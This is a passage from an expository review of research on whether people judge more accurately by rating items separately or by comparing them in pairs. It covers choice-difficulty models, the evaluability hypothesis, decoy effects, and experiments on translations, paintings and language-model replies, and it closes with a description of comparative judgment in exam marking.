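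The fit is weakest for the phone plans, the only type of choice in the table where every problem has a right answer. For the lotteries and dated payments, an "error" is usually a departure from preferences that Shubatt and Yang estimated from people's choices. But in a separate lottery experiment, where the payment scheme created right answers, people also made fewer errors when the fraction was higher. A larger problem with applying these results to essay marking is that every option was a short list of numbers. Phone plans may be hard to compare mostly because of the arithmetic, whereas a marker first has to notice an essay's merits and then decide how much each is worth.

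### The similarity that comparisons need

Under Shubatt and Yang's formula, two options are harder to compare when more of the difference between them consists of advantages that offset each other. Similarity alone doesn't make a comparison easy. Halving every difference between two options halves both the value gap and the total dissimilarity, so the ratio of the two stays the same. Two very different phone plans are easy to compare if one is far cheaper on every charge.

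Suppose a writer revises a draft by improving only the opening, which adds 3 marks. The revision has no disadvantages, so the fraction (the gap divided by the sum of advantages and disadvantages) is 1. If she instead improves the opening by 6 marks and makes the ending 3 marks worse, the gap is still 3 marks but the fraction falls to 0.33. If a funny, badly spelled story has advantages worth 40 marks and disadvantages worth 37 compared with a correct, dull description of a town, the gap is again 3 marks but the fraction is 0.04. Two drafts of one essay are usually easier to compare than two unrelated pieces because there is less to trade off, but a revision that improves some parts and worsens others can still be hard to judge.

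The case for comparing similar options therefore holds only if they have few opposing differences relative to the gap in their values. This is less likely when the options are close in value, because the gap is smaller. Having similar features helps only if it reduces the opposing differences proportionally more than the gap.

In *Random Choice and Differentiation* (2023), He and Natenzon reach a related conclusion by splitting the difference between two options into quality and variety. Variety makes the options harder to compare without making either one better. To separate the two parts, they imagine replacing the first option with one of equal value that is as easy as possible to compare with the second. The first option differs from its replacement only in variety, and the remaining difference between the replacement and the second option is quality. Researchers can estimate both parts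 from choices between pairs, without deciding beforehand how much each feature matters, as He and Natenzon show with the rectangle data.

A drawback of their measure, which uses ordinary geometric distance, is that it can rate a choice with a tradeoff as easier than one without. Suppose three features matter equally. One option is better than a reference by 4 on the first feature and equal on the rest. Another is worse by 1 on the first, better by 2 on the second and better by 3 on the third. Both are better by 4 overall, but the second option is geometrically closer to the reference (3.7 against 4), so the simplest version of the model makes it the easier choice. Shubatt and Yang tested a class of models with different distance measures and found that they fitted the phone-plan choices about as well overall as their own model did. But the data strongly contradicted those models' predictions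 for options with no disadvantages.

All of these experiments compare how people do on different pairs of options. They show which pairs are easier to compare, and the rectangle results suggest that shared error is part of the reason. The experiments don't show that people would have done worse by judging each phone plan or rectangle separately.

### Features that are hard to judge alone

Other experiments do vary whether people see the options together. In *separate evaluation*, each person sees one option, and in *joint evaluation*, each person sees both. In the best-known experiment, from *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Hsee asked people how much they would pay for used dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new, while people who saw both offered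 more for the one with more entries.

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. According to the *evaluability hypothesis*, features that are hard to judge in isolation get more weight in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation. In a 1999 review, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues use the hypothesis to explain many reversals of the same kind.

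Suppose the extra entries add $10 to the larger dictionary's value and the torn cover takes away $4, so it is worth $6 more than the smaller one. If people who see only one dictionary ignore the number of entries, they will offer $4 less on average for the larger one. Asking a thousand more people to judge one dictionary each would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. People who see both dictionaries notice the difference in entries, which is one way a direct comparison can be more accurate than subtracting one separate score from another.

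The people who saw both dictionaries still named a price for each, so the experiment supports showing options together but not replacing scores with verdicts of "better" or "worse". People who saw only one dictionary might also have given weight to its number of entries if they had been told how many such dictionaries usually have. An experienced marker may already have a sense of what is typical for essays, and so would gain less from seeing two together.

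Some reversals are plain mistakes, because one option contains everything in the other. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware rated 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks what such reversals show about how reliable each way of judging is. In one of his examples, which Marginal Revolution (2018) describes in a post of the same title, people who saw only one packet of baseball cards tended to value 10 good cards more highly than 10 good cards and 3 lesser ones. Joint evaluation gives the right answer in both cases, as long as the broken pieces are no great nuisance and the lesser cards are worth something.

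### Job candidates and later performance

The dictionary has no agreed price, so Hsee's experiment can't show which group was right. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) reports an experiment with a better standard for judging choices. College students in a Harvard laboratory acted as employers, deciding whether to hire people for a task. They knew each candidate's gender and first-round performance, and were paid according to how the person they hired did in a second round. Instead of choosing a candidate they had seen, they could take one at random.

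The lower-performing candidate had scored slightly below average. Men and women didn't differ significantly in performance in either round, and first-round performance predicted second-round performance equally well for both. An employer who chose by gender stereotype would therefore lose money on average.

Employers relied more on individual performance when they saw candidates together, and more on stereotypes when they saw them separately. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation is more profitable. Their experiment is stronger evidence than a reversal in prices, because the second round showed how good each candidate was.

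The result also fits the evaluability hypothesis, since a test score is hard to interpret alone and easier beside another. When the candidates are a man and a woman, the error from a gender stereotype is specific to each candidate, so comparing the two doesn't cancel it. The visible difference in scores seems to have outweighed the stereotype. But the choice was unusually easy, because gender had no bearing on performance and the candidate with the better score therefore had no relevant disadvantage. Real applicants differ in experience, references and much else, and an employer who sees two together still has to decide how much each difference matters.

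### Differences that matter only side by side

Joint evaluation can also draw attention to a difference that matters little. Conversable Economist (2018) describes another of Sunstein's examples, which compares two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003 percent sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent. People who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc model, while people who saw both offered more for the one with less distortion. The evaluability hypothesis explains this in the same way as the dictionary result. But more entries make a dictionary more useful, whereas a listener may never hear the difference between 0.003 and 0.01 percent distortion.

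Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that joint evaluation often leads people to choose badly, because they compare options side by side but then live with only the one they chose. For example, a buyer sees two televisions together in a shop and pays more for the slightly sharper picture, then takes that one home and never sees the other again. Differences in amount are the most likely to mislead people, because a number that looks large beside another may mean little on its own.

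Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. In one, people imagined selling different numbers of books and predicted how happy they would be. Predicted happiness differed more between selling 80 and 160 books, and between 160 and 240, when people considered several outcomes together than when each person considered only one. As in the original experiment, considering outcomes together didn't exaggerate differences in kind. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* entry in a catalogue of replications dates the paper to 2021 and classes the overall result as mixed.

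Nobody in the book experiment sold any books, so saying that the joint group "overpredicted" the difference assumes that the people who imagined one outcome were closer to the truth. That is plausible for an author who experiences only one level of sales and has no strong expectations. But an author who had hoped to sell 240 copies and sold 80 would probably make the comparison herself, and the joint group might then predict her disappointment better.

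If distinction bias affects marking, a marker who reads two essays together may notice more differences between them but judge them less well, because she gives too much weight to the most visible ones, such as length or layout.

### When a third option changes the choice

Suppose shoppers can't decide between a cheap television with a basic picture and an expensive one with an excellent picture. The shop then adds a third, which costs more than the expensive one and has a slightly worse picture. Hardly anyone buys it, but more people choose the one with the excellent picture. Researchers call this the *attraction effect* and the added option a *decoy*.

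Shubatt and Yang show that a sensible person with limited information could be misled in this way. Suppose she knows only that the first two options each have a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Her best guess for each is 0.5. If she then learns that the second is better than a decoy, about which she knew equally little, her best guess for the second rises to 0.67, while her guess for the first stays at 0.5. She therefore chooses the second, even if it is worse than the first.

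In their model, the effect arises when the main options are hard to compare with each other and the decoy is easier to compare with one than with the other. That difference was large in the Caltech lotteries. Students liked the safe and risky lotteries equally. One decoy had a smaller prize and a lower probability of winning than the safe lottery, and students chose the safe lottery over it 96 percent of the time, but chose the risky lottery over it only 67 percent of the time.

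Researchers have given similar attention to two other effects of adding a third option. In the *similarity effect*, the new option takes choices mainly from the one it resembles. In the *compromise effect*, an extreme new option makes the one now in the middle more popular. Most of the evidence for all three effects came from consumer choices until *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) extended the research to simple perceptual decisions.

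It is less clear how often decoys matter in ordinary life. Most experiments describe each product with a few numbers, such as a price and a rating for picture quality. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) points out that shoppers choosing a screen usually look at the picture itself, and says that only five known studies had found the effect without highly stylised descriptions. Markers also read the essays themselves, so decoys may influence them less than they influence participants in these experiments.

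*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports two studies in which adding a third option changed the usual reversals between joint and separate evaluation. Findings about two options seen together therefore may not apply to a judge who ranks a whole pile. Showing two essays at a time avoids an obvious decoy, but a marker may still remember a third essay they have just seen.

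### Cycles built from small differences

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people's choices can run in consistent, predictable cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. He proposed that when two options are nearly equal on one feature, a person may ignore that feature and decide by another. But across a series of options, these small differences can add up to one that is too large to ignore.

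Suppose a marker thinks content matters most, but treats two essays as equal in content if they are within 5 marks of each other, and then prefers the one with better spelling. She has three essays to compare:

| Essay | Marks for content | Marks for spelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 9 |
| B | 63 | 8 |
| C | 66 | 7 |

She prefers A to B and B to C because the essays in each pair are only 3 marks apart in content and the first of the two has better spelling. But she prefers C to A because its content is 6 marks better. She would give the same answers every time, so averaging repeated verdicts wouldn't remove the cycle.

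This cycle comes from comparing neighbouring essays, unlike the earlier one, which came from a judge counting how many criteria each essay won. If content really matters most, the marker gets both close pairs wrong and the distant pair right. An exam board that used only close pairs would rank the essays A, B, C and would discover the conflict only by comparing A with C. Separate marks for content on a fine enough scale would have kept the 3-mark differences, if the marker could give such marks reliably.

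Such cycles appear to be uncommon outside experiments built to produce them. Tversky said his results held under particular conditions, and He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review that found only a few exceptions to the rule that majority preferences don't run in cycles. Their models can't produce such a cycle, because the option of higher value is always chosen more than half the time. Ease of comparison therefore explains why people hesitate or contradict themselves over hard pairs, but not why someone might be reliably wrong about close ones.

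### Whether one way of viewing is accurate

Deciding whether the joint or the separate judgment is correct requires a standard independent of both. The joint judgment is correct for the baseball cards, where one packet includes the other, and for the job candidates, whose later performance provided a check. For the television, the best standard is how much the owner enjoys it at home, which favours judging it alone. Agreement among people can't serve as the standard, because those who see one dictionary may agree with one another and still contradict those who see both.

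Separate valuations can also reverse the order of the same options when the unit of the answer changes. Shubatt and Yang asked 151 people about lotteries such as a 98 percent chance of $4.50 and a 23 percent chance of $19.50. When people chose between a safe lottery and a risky one, they usually took the safe one. When they stated the certain amount of money each lottery was worth to them, they gave the risky ones higher values on average. Other participants stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, and they gave the safe ones higher values. Payments at different dates produced the same kind of reversal among 152 people.

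They argue that people price a lottery by comparing it with a list of prices. A 98 percent chance of $4.50 is almost the same as a sum of money, so people can place it accurately. A 23 percent chance of $19.50 is harder to place, so their answers drift towards the middle of the list, which makes the lottery look more valuable. When the list consists of chances of winning $24, the risky lottery becomes the easier one to place. Consistent with this, people reported 56 percent more uncertainty about the risky lotteries than the safe ones when they answered in money, and 16 percent less when they answered in chances. If markers treat a scale from 0 to 100 in the same way, an unusual essay will tend to get a mark near the middle, whatever its quality, because they can't place it.

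This doesn't establish that direct choices are correct. Shubatt and Yang's model assumes that a choice between two options, though noisy, favours the better one. It can't represent the error Hsee and Zhang describe, in which a judge gives too much weight to a feature because the other option makes it conspicuous. Shubatt and Yang say that the right method depends on the researcher's purpose.

When no outside standard exists, it helps to find out why people value options differently when they see them together or apart. A researcher could tell people who see only one dictionary how many entries is typical. If they then offer more for the larger dictionary, the earlier separate offers differed because people lacked that information, and the joint valuation is the better guide. She could also let people listen to each CD player on a different day. If they can't tell the players apart, people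 who compared them side by side gave distortion too much weight.

Sometimes both answers are still reasonable after such checks because they serve different purposes. A reader who will see only one essay doesn't care how it compares with others, but an exam board does because it has to rank candidates. Reading two essays together may show the board that one is better organised, but the board still has to decide how many marks organisation deserves.

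## Experiments in which the same items are both rated and compared

To test whether comparing reduces error, researchers have had people rate and compare the same photographs, translations, paintings or replies from language models, then checked whether the ratings or the comparisons were better. If each item had a different rater, differences in leniency between raters would give comparisons an unfair advantage.

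### Errors against known answers

The experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* avoid this problem. They used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In each task, 100 workers received one of two versions at random. One version asked for a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The other showed the items in pairs and asked which had the higher number. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same worker was higher. They counted a tie as half an error.

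| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
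| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(The taglines and search results have no right answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.)

Comparisons did better than ratings in all seven tasks. Some of the differences, such as the 4 points for ages, are small enough that they could be due to chance. But if neither method were better, all seven tasks would favour the same one only about 1 time in 64. Each pair of ratings came from one worker, so differences in leniency between workers can't explain the advantage. Workers may have noticed more when they saw both items, or they may have made extra errors turning an impression into a number when they rated.

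The distance results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Workers who compared distances were right 83 percent of the time, so people on the site evidently knew something about American geography. Workers who wrote down distances put them in the right order only 54 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. A large gain from comparing may therefore mean only that the rating task was unusually hard.

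### From verdicts to final estimates

Fewer wrong verdicts don't guarantee better estimates, because a verdict carries less information than a number. The researchers checked this for three tasks. They repeatedly picked five workers at random from each version and estimated the items' values from their answers. They then rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1 and compared them.

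| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

(The rank correlation is 1 when the estimated order is exactly right and about 0 when it is unrelated to the true order.)

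Ratings and comparisons effectively tied on squared error for spelling, where comparisons were noisiest. The error was 0.008 lower for ratings, but it varied between groups of five workers with a standard deviation of 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for ratings. The paper nevertheless takes this difference as support for its theory that comparisons do worse than ratings when comparisons are too noisy. The difference for piano notes is also small relative to its variation, so only the distance task has a clear winner by this measure. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks.

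A rating of a paragraph gives the number of mistakes in it, while comparisons show only which paragraphs have more. The test removed this advantage of ratings by stretching the values to a standard range, which favoured comparisons. However, it also used five workers for each method, which favoured ratings because they took longer. In the spelling task, about 18 workers could have made comparisons in the total time that five workers spent on ratings.

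### Agreement on translations

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers usually measure agreement. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) wanted to improve a translation program with human feedback, and in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* they tested which kind people give most reliably. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations from different programs. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, one at a time. Another 14 compared the two translations of each sentence and could answer "no preference". Both groups judged some items twice, so the researchers could also check whether each person gave the same answer both times.

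The measure was *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

| Agreement | Raw ratings | Standardized ratings | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between judges | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| With oneself | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |

Comparers agreed with one another about as much as raters did. Standardizing each rater's scores raised agreement between raters by about a fifth. That gain was the only statistically significant difference in agreement between judges, so standardized ratings were not clearly better than comparisons. Comparers agreed with themselves more than raters did, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16 times in 100.

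Some of the disagreement between raters came from using the scale differently, and standardizing the ratings removed it without requiring further judgments. Researchers who test comparisons against raw ratings can therefore credit comparing with an improvement that standardizing could have produced.

Two years later, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, cited the experiment as showing that comparing translations is not easier than rating them, with agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures exclude the judges who agreed least with themselves, leaving 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14 comparers. When Kreutzer and colleagues instead dropped the translations that people disagreed about most, keeping at least 70 percent, agreement was higher for comparisons, at 0.35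 against 0.32 for ratings. The experiment is better read as favoring neither method, because the result depends on which data are excluded.

The alphas for the two methods also measure agreement about different things. Two raters can agree by giving a garbled sentence a 1 and a fluent sentence from another talk a 5. Comparers choose only between versions of the same sentence, so they have fewer easy chances to agree. Converting each rater's scores into judgments on the same pairs would make the alphas more comparable.

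### The same experts, both methods

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) made that conversion in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They had 15 experts in Chinese painting judge 150 works, with 5 experts each for flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Each expert gave 50 paintings whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, each expert compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

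Judges agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when judges' rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The difference was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, which suggests that comparing helps most when the criterion is vague.

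But these figures are based on far more comparisons than ratings. For each quality, an expert rated every painting once but compared it with about 24 others. A ranking built from 24 judgments per painting should be steadier than one built from a single judgment, even if each comparison is as noisy as a rating. Zhao and colleagues say they ran checks that equalize the number of judgments. In the relevant check, they converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs, but those verdicts still come from only 50 ratings.

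The check is useful for a different reason. It sets one comparison against the order of two ratings by the same expert, so neither side benefits from averaging. The experts' comparisons still agreed more often:

| Agreement among five experts on the same pairs | Comparisons | Converted ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five gave the same verdict | 42% | 29% |
| At least four gave the same verdict | 66% | 53% |
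| Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, maximum 1) | 0.37 | 0.31 |

This is the fairest part of the experiment, and it shows a modest advantage for comparing. Part of that advantage probably comes from the coarse scale, since an expert with only five scores for 50 paintings must give many of them the same score. Task order may also have contributed, because the experts always rated first and so already knew the paintings when they compared them, even after two days' rest. But the researchers gave the experts reference paintings for the rating scale to consult throughout, which should have helped the ratings.

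Agreement among the experts doesn't show that they were right. The closest thing to an independent standard was a sorting of the paintings into high, medium and low quality, which experts reached through discussion. Given three paintings, one from each tier, rankings from comparisons put them in the order of their tiers 92 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for rankings from ratings. The comparison rankings again had the advantage of using many more judgments.

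Individual experts were also consistent when comparing. They gave the same answer to 78 to 93 percent of repeated pairs, and fewer than 5 percent of any expert's sets of three paintings violated transitivity. Cycles like those Tversky produced in the laboratory don't seem to have been a serious problem here.

### Seeing both items without choosing between them

In the experiments so far, judges who saw two items together also gave a different kind of answer. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, separate the two changes. They had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways:

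- In separate marking, the translator sees one translation, marks every error and labels it minor or major. The errors determine the score.
- In side-by-side marking, she does the same with two translations of the same text in view.
- In side-by-side choice, she sees both and says which is better, whether it is much better, or whether they are about the same.

The same three translators judged each text under all three methods. Agreement on which translation was better, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was:

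| Language pair | Separate marking | Side-by-side marking | Side-by-side choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Agreement was highest when translators saw both translations side by side and marked the errors in each. When they chose between the two without marking errors, agreement was only slightly higher than when they marked each translation separately. The gains weren't statistically significant for these professionals, so the experiment can't establish that either side-by-side method is more reliable than separate marking. But the results don't support the idea that the benefit comes from choosing instead of scoring.

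It also shows how a side-by-side view can turn item-specific error into shared error. Machine translations of one text often contain the same mistake. If a translator marks it in one translation and misses it in the other, her marks indicate a difference that doesn't exist. For translations from Chinese, a translator's marks for such mistakes matched 27 percent of the time when she marked the translations separately and 68 percent of the time when she saw them side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 percent.

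The rate also rose for translations that the translators never saw side by side, from 27 to 47 percent and from 46 to 64 percent. That is about half the full gain, so seeing both translations together doesn't explain all of the improvement. Song and colleagues suggest that practice with pairs sharpened the translators' standards. But they collected the separate marks in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so a year of other work could have had the same effect.

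Translators also gave more ties when they saw both versions. When the source text was Chinese, the two translations tied in 7 percent of cases with separate marking, 17 percent with side-by-side marking and 19 percent with side-by-side choice. Some of the differences found by separate marking therefore probably arose from which errors a translator happened to notice.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

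If rating and comparing both measured quality with little noise, they would usually put items in the same order. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons for pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. When people judged 500 pairs, the ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59 percent of them.

That figure overstates the conflict, because in about three quarters of these cases the replies tied under one method but not the other. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14 percent of all pairs. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons, 41 percent against 31, partly because people gave the top score to a large share of replies, which hid differences between good replies.

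Even so, when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of cases. This could mean that people value different things when they rate and when they compare. Bansal and colleagues favour this explanation, but their evidence is mixed. They say people gave higher ratings to denser replies and preferred accuracy when comparing, yet in an example they describe in detail, the people comparing preferred the denser reply.

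Noise alone could explain the conflicts. If each method picked the better reply 78 percent of the time and their errors were independent, they would pick opposite winners in about 34 percent of cases, which matches the observed rate. The conflicting pairs were also closer in perceived quality, as expected if noise caused the conflicts. The experiment therefore shows that either at least one method is often wrong about replies of similar quality or "better" has no single meaning for them. It does not show which method to trust.

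### Training a program on each kind of judgment

Researchers can also test judgments by training a program on them. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a *reward estimator*, a program that learns from human judgments to predict how good a new translation is. One version learned from standardized ratings averaged over raters, and another learned from comparisons through a Bradley–Terry model. Human judgments of 800 translations were too few on their own, so both versions also learned from 90,000 translations scored by computer.

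The researchers checked each version's predictions for 1,314 new translations against the number of edits needed to turn each translation into one written by a person. Good predictions should be higher when fewer edits are needed, so the correlation should be negative. It was -0.22 for the version trained on ratings and -0.13 for the version trained on comparisons. Both correlations are weak, but the ratings were clearly more useful.

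The researchers then trained the translation program to earn high scores from each estimator. On BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, the original program scored 27.0. Its score rose to 28.1 with the estimator trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons.

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that more reliable feedback leads to better estimators and better translations. In a control experiment, however, they replaced the human judgments with simulated ones, calculated from the overlap between each translation and a human translation. These judgments had no human inconsistency, yet the gap between the methods was even wider, with correlations of 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons. Ratings must therefore have had some advantage that doesn't depend on how reliably people give them. The most likely one is that a score contains more information,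 which lets a program learn from differences between translations of unrelated sentences as well as between two translations of one sentence. The small amount of data may also have done more harm to the estimator trained on comparisons, since Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that it fitted the training examples too closely.

The choice of test can also favour one method. Bansal and colleagues trained one program on a language model's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each program then picked the best of 64 replies to a request. When people compared the replies with those of an older model, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11 percentage points over unselected replies, while training on ratings raised it by 5. When people rated the replies instead, the gains were about 4 points for training on comparisons and 5 for training on ratings. Training on comparisons therefore looked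 much better only when the test also used comparisons.

### Time per judgment

Advocates of comparison often say that it is faster. In the seven online tasks, workers finished the whole comparison version in 27 to 73 percent of the time the rating version took. But if each item appeared in one pair, the comparison version needed only half as many answers. One comparison would then have taken less time than one rating for spelling, distances and ages, about the same time for piano notes, and more time for the other three tasks.

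The painting experts spent a median of 12 to 46 seconds rating a painting, depending on the expert, and 21 to 28 seconds comparing a pair. Dividing the total hours by the number of judgments gives averages of about 34 seconds per painting and 42 seconds per pair, so comparing two paintings once was quicker than rating both. But each painting appeared in so many pairs that the comparisons took 108 hours in total, compared with 7 for the ratings.

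Having more experts rate the paintings would have produced an equally stable ranking in less time than having experts compare them. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. By the usual formula for averaging judges, the average of nine experts' ratings would be as stable as the combined ranking from five experts' comparisons. Nine raters for each type of painting would have taken about 13 hours in total. This calculation somewhat overstates the time comparisons need, since the researchers could have used fewer pairs. In a trial with an AI model's comparisons, the ranking had largely settled well before 612 pairs per type. But comparisons would need to keep their higher correlation in about an eighth of the time to match the 13 hours for ratings.

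Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between translations side by side costs about a third less than marking the errors in each one separately. The saving may come from not having to mark errors, which a translator could also avoid by giving each translation a single overall score.

In *best–worst scaling*, a judge sees a small set of items and picks the best and the worst. With four items, those two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested the method on judgments of how positive or negative words and phrases are. With the same total number of judgments, it gave significantly more reliable results than a rating scale, and the advantage was greatest at about five judgments per item or fewer. Reliability here means the consistency of the scores. Each best–worst judgment also requires reading several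 items, while a rating requires reading only one.

### How close the pairs were

An experiment can show that comparison is more accurate overall without showing that it helps when two items are nearly equal. Suppose again that markers' errors have a standard deviation of 10 marks, and that comparing halves the variance of the difference between two essays. Comparing then raises the share of correct verdicts from 58 to 62 percent for essays 3 marks apart, from 80 to 88 percent for essays 12 marks apart, and from 98 to nearly 100 percent for essays 30 marks apart. Most of the improvement in a mixed set of pairs may therefore come from pairs that are moderately far apart.

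The seven online tasks used consecutive questions without selecting pairs that were close in value, and the results pool all the pairs. Many of those pairs must have been easy, since error rates were as low as 6 percent for circles. The paintings ranged from good to poor, and the experts compared half of all possible pairs, so the agreement figures combine pairs of nearly equal paintings with pairs that hardly anyone would dispute.

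From the available translations, Kreutzer and colleagues chose the 400 pairs that were furthest apart on an automatic measure of quality and closest in length. Even so, comparers said their main difficulty was telling apart translations that were similar or similarly bad. Raters complained more about weighing different kinds of error. On a scale where 10 meant very easy, comparers gave their task an average of 5.7 and raters gave theirs 4.8.

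The comparers' complaint seems to contradict the theory that options with similar features are easier to compare. But similar translations may also be almost equal in quality, and the experiment didn't test whether separate ratings ordered them any better than comparisons did.

Song and colleagues come closest to testing near-equal options. For each language pair, they chose five pairs of translation programs whose average quality an automatic measure couldn't distinguish with statistical confidence. The difference between programs was significant in 6 of the 10 pairs with separate marking, 6 with side-by-side marking, and 8 with side-by-side choice. All three methods put the programs in the same order except in one pair, where side-by-side choice reversed it by a margin that could easily be chance. Side-by-side choice may therefore be somewhat better at separating close programs, though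 a significant difference can also reflect a bias that the translators share. Two programs can be equal on average while one does much better on a particular sentence, so many of the individual choices may have been easy.

In the same experiment, some pairs of translation programs produced similar wording and others didn't, but agreement was not clearly related to this similarity. This counts against the simple advice to compare options that look alike. It doesn't refute the more careful version, because similar wording probably reduced the differences in quality along with the errors. Agreement in the side-by-side methods was highest for the shortest texts, as expected if memory limits comparisons of long ones.

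Researchers who study image quality make the strongest claims about small differences. *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024) says that ratings lack sensitivity when two images are nearly equal in quality, and that people detect such differences better by comparing. *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (2023) makes the same claim and cites several earlier studies. Both papers state this as background to their work on choosing pairs, not as a result of their own. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) says that comparing has less measurement error than rating, but it cites work by the team that ran the seven online tasks, so its support overlaps with evidence already described.

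The claim is plausible for images, because a viewer can look back and forth between two versions of one photograph and see where they differ. The guide adds that rating is especially difficult when images have different kinds of damage, such as blur in one and compression in another. Comparing such images would also require judging which kind of damage is worse, so seeing them together wouldn't remove the difficulty.

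A direct test would have the same people rate and compare items with known values, such as ages or distances. Half would rate first and half would compare first, and researchers would report errors separately by the size of the gap between the items' values. For judgments of worth, researchers could estimate the gaps from a large separate panel, though any bias the panel members shared would affect those estimates.

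| Task | Design | Closeness of pairs | Measure | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven online tasks (*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*) | 100 workers per task, assigned to one method at random | Not selected | Wrong or conflicting verdicts | Comparisons in all seven |
| Spelling, distances and piano notes (same paper) | Five workers per method | Not selected | Squared error of final estimates | Comparisons for distances, no clear winner for the others |
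| Translations (Kreutzer and colleagues) | 16 raters and 14 comparers | Chosen to differ in quality | Agreement between judges | No clear winner |
| Translations (same paper) | Programs trained on each kind of judgment | Chosen to differ in quality | Accuracy of predicted quality | Ratings |
| Chinese paintings (Zhao and colleagues) | Same 15 experts, who always rated first | Mixed | Agreement on the same pairs | Comparisons, modestly |
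| Translations (Song and colleagues) | Same translators, with separate marks from a year earlier | Programs close in average quality | Agreement between judges | Side-by-side marking, but not significantly |
| Replies from a language model (Bansal and colleagues) | Ratings and comparisons of 500 pairs | Not selected | Conflict between the methods | Not testable without right answers |

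## Evidence from exam marking and from the valuation of research

Researchers have tried comparative judgment on students' work since the 1990s, and a few people have used it to estimate what research papers and charitable grants are worth. Nobody knows the true value of any of these, so the evidence mostly shows how far judges agree with themselves and with one another.

### From verdicts to a reliability coefficient

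In a typical comparative assessment, each judge sees two *scripts*, or pieces of students' work, and chooses the better one. A program usually picks the pairs at random, while ensuring that every script appears about equally often and is seen by different judges. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the judges' choices to estimate each script's value and its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

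Most researchers then report a coefficient called *scale separation reliability*:

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the scripts' estimated values, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. The coefficient estimates the share of this variance that comes from real differences between scripts. If the variance is 4 and the average squared error is 1, the coefficient is 0.75. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.7.

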